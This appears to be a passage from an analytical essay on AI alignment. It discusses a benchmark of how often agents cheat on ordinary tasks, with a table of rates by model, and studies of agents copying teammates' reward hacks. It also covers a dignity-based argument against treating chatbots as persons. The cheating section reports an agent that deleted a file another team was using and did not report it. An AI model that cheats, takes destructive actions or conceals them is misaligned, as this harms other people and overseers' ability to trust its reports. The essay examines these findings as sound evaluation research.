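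Narayanan and Kapoor assume that a model's maker has no control over its use. A maker that also runs the product, or can inspect the businesses that do, can combine training with measures that use information the model lacks. Their argument also counts against the claim that these harms are inherent in models, because if safety is not a property of the model alone, neither is harm.

### What differences between models can prove

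Tests of cheating by AI agents show how much model behaviour can vary in the same setting. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It includes a test of how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks, covering 20 models and 25 scenarios. In one case that Faisal describes, an agent that had to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. The table gives the share of runs in which selected models cheated, averaged over the scenarios.

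| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

A cheating rate of 0.8% refutes the claim that every working agent must cheat often, so a company whose agent cheats in half its runs cannot blame the nature of language models. But no model had a rate of zero, so the results are consistent with the claim that every agent will cheat sometimes. They don't prove it, because someone may yet build an agent that never cheats.

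The figures also cannot show that alignment training made the difference. The models differ in skill, for example, and an agent that can do a task properly has less need for a shortcut. The gap between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5 is better evidence because both models come from the same developer, but Anthropic may have changed many things between the two. Small gaps are weak evidence that one model cheats less than another. According to Faisal, the plausible range for Opus 5.5's cheating rate is 1.2% to 7.8%, so it may not cheat less than Gemini 4 Neon.

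Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) treats the cheating rates it measured as lower bounds, because its automated monitor may miss some cases. NIST, the American standards institute, presents its own cheating figures as what its tool detected, not as an absolute claim about any model. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. It sells private evaluations to AI developers but pays for the public ones itself.

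A low score on one test does not mean a model is safe in general. Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest on a test of whether agents obey malicious instructions hidden in the material they read. Cheating on a task is also different from sycophancy, which Gray Swan measures separately.

A low rate of cheating in one setting does not guarantee a low rate in another. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 preregistered experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat, and 94% of those that saw an accepted cheat cheated too. Most agents copied the cheat even when it was labelled as rejected. The cheating also carried over to a new problem with no teammates' work to copy, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen a successful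 cheat cheated again, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty record.

In Vaid's experiments, agents changed their behaviour in response to what they had seen, without any new training, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But developers may be able to train away the readiness to copy a cheat, which Vaid did not test. Meanwhile, a company that runs agents in teams can test whole teams and keep rejected cheats out of the record that other agents read.

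### Treating a chatbot as a person

Suppose a developer overcame all these difficulties and built a chatbot that was truthful, frank and fair in every conversation. Van der Rijt, Coelho Mollo and Vaassen (2025), in *AI Mimicry and Human Dignity*, argue that many people would still wrong themselves by talking to it. Their argument rests on a theory of dignity that draws on the philosopher Stephen Darwall:

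1. Dignity is a standing that moral agents have in relation to one another. If someone steps on your foot, you may simply demand that he move, and he owes you compliance or a reason.
2. To treat something as a moral agent is to accept that it can make such claims on you. This is respectful between equals, but it is submission if the other party cannot recognize your claims in return.
3. Current chatbots cannot recognize anyone's claims, because they lack moral and rational attitudes.
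4. They nevertheless invite people to treat them as moral agents, by apologizing, advising and seeming to care.

People who accept the invitation therefore fail to respect themselves as they should. Van der Rijt and colleagues compare them to the Roman senators in the story that Caligula wanted to make his horse a consul. The appointment itself would be funny, but the senators would be humiliated if they had to seek the horse's opinion. Similarly, thanking a toaster is harmless, but it would be humiliating if an employer required it.

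They do not object to every use of chatbots. They compare asking for the weather in Oslo over the next two hours to pressing a button on a cash machine. But they do object to asking which sources on the Middle East are most reliable, because the question presupposes a judgement that they think a chatbot cannot make. They accept a helpdesk chatbot that sends a link for rebooking a flight, but argue that a customer with a complaint wants someone to acknowledge a wrong, which a chatbot's "I am sorry" does not do. They consider companion chatbots the worst case, because these are meant to be treated as friends or partners. Evidence that companions relieve loneliness would not change this verdict, because in their view putting one's interests above one's dignity is a failure of self-respect.

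On this view, the man with the restaurant lowers himself as much by taking advice from a frank chatbot as by enjoying praise from a flattering one. Better behaviour from the chatbot does not help, and a more convincing imitation of concern might make things worse.

The weakest step in the argument is the inference that someone who asks a chatbot for a judgement is submitting to its authority. Someone who follows a chess program's suggestion relies on it to find good moves without supposing that it has any claim on her. A person who asks a chatbot for reliable sources may likewise assume only that its answers tend to be right, and saying "please" may just be habit. Van der Rijt and colleagues reply that people respond to human-like cues even when they know better. This is plausible, but the size of the problem is then a question for psychologists, and their paper does not measure how many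 users come to regard a chatbot as an equal.

Van der Rijt and colleagues' argument also leaves developers more to do than its conclusion suggests. It assumes a chatbot that imitates a person, but they attribute the imitation to training and possibly to system prompts, both of which a company can change. They accept that a chatbot could work as an impersonal list of tips that other people have found useful. A model that reported such tips with their sources, and never wrote "I understand" or "I'm sorry", would avoid much of what they object to. A companion could not change in this way and remain a companion, so the offence, if it is one, is inherent only in companions. It would also disappear if future systems acquired the capacities that current ones lack, a possibility they leave aside.

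No experiment could show whether the offence to dignity is real. A user who is better informed, less lonely and happy with the arrangement has no loss that a researcher could record, so calling it a harm requires the theory of dignity as well as the facts. Someone who rejects the theory can still accept the practical point about pressure. When a train company hides its telephone number behind a chatbot, customers with a complaint cannot choose to speak to a person, and the company can give them that choice by employing people to answer.

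### What each argument takes for granted

Relaxing the assumptions behind these arguments leaves the following remedies open.

| Claim | What it holds fixed | Remedy left open |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can verify that a model is aligned | A general-purpose model that people may use in any situation and can know only through limited observation | Narrower uses, disguised tests, monitoring after release, and the means to withdraw a model quickly |
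| Models are open to manipulation through their prompts | A model that takes instructions from whatever users type | Forms or buttons in place of free text, and filters outside the model |
| Human preferences are a poor or disputed standard | One assistant for everyone, trained on one pool of ratings | Standards for particular roles, set with the people affected |
| Training cannot govern how people use a model | A model that lacks information about its use, and a maker with no control over it | Training for harms that the conversation reveals, and product safeguards for the rest |
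| Treating a chatbot as a person offends one's own dignity | A chatbot that imitates a person but cannot respect one | Impersonal tools, and human staff for complaints and personal advice |
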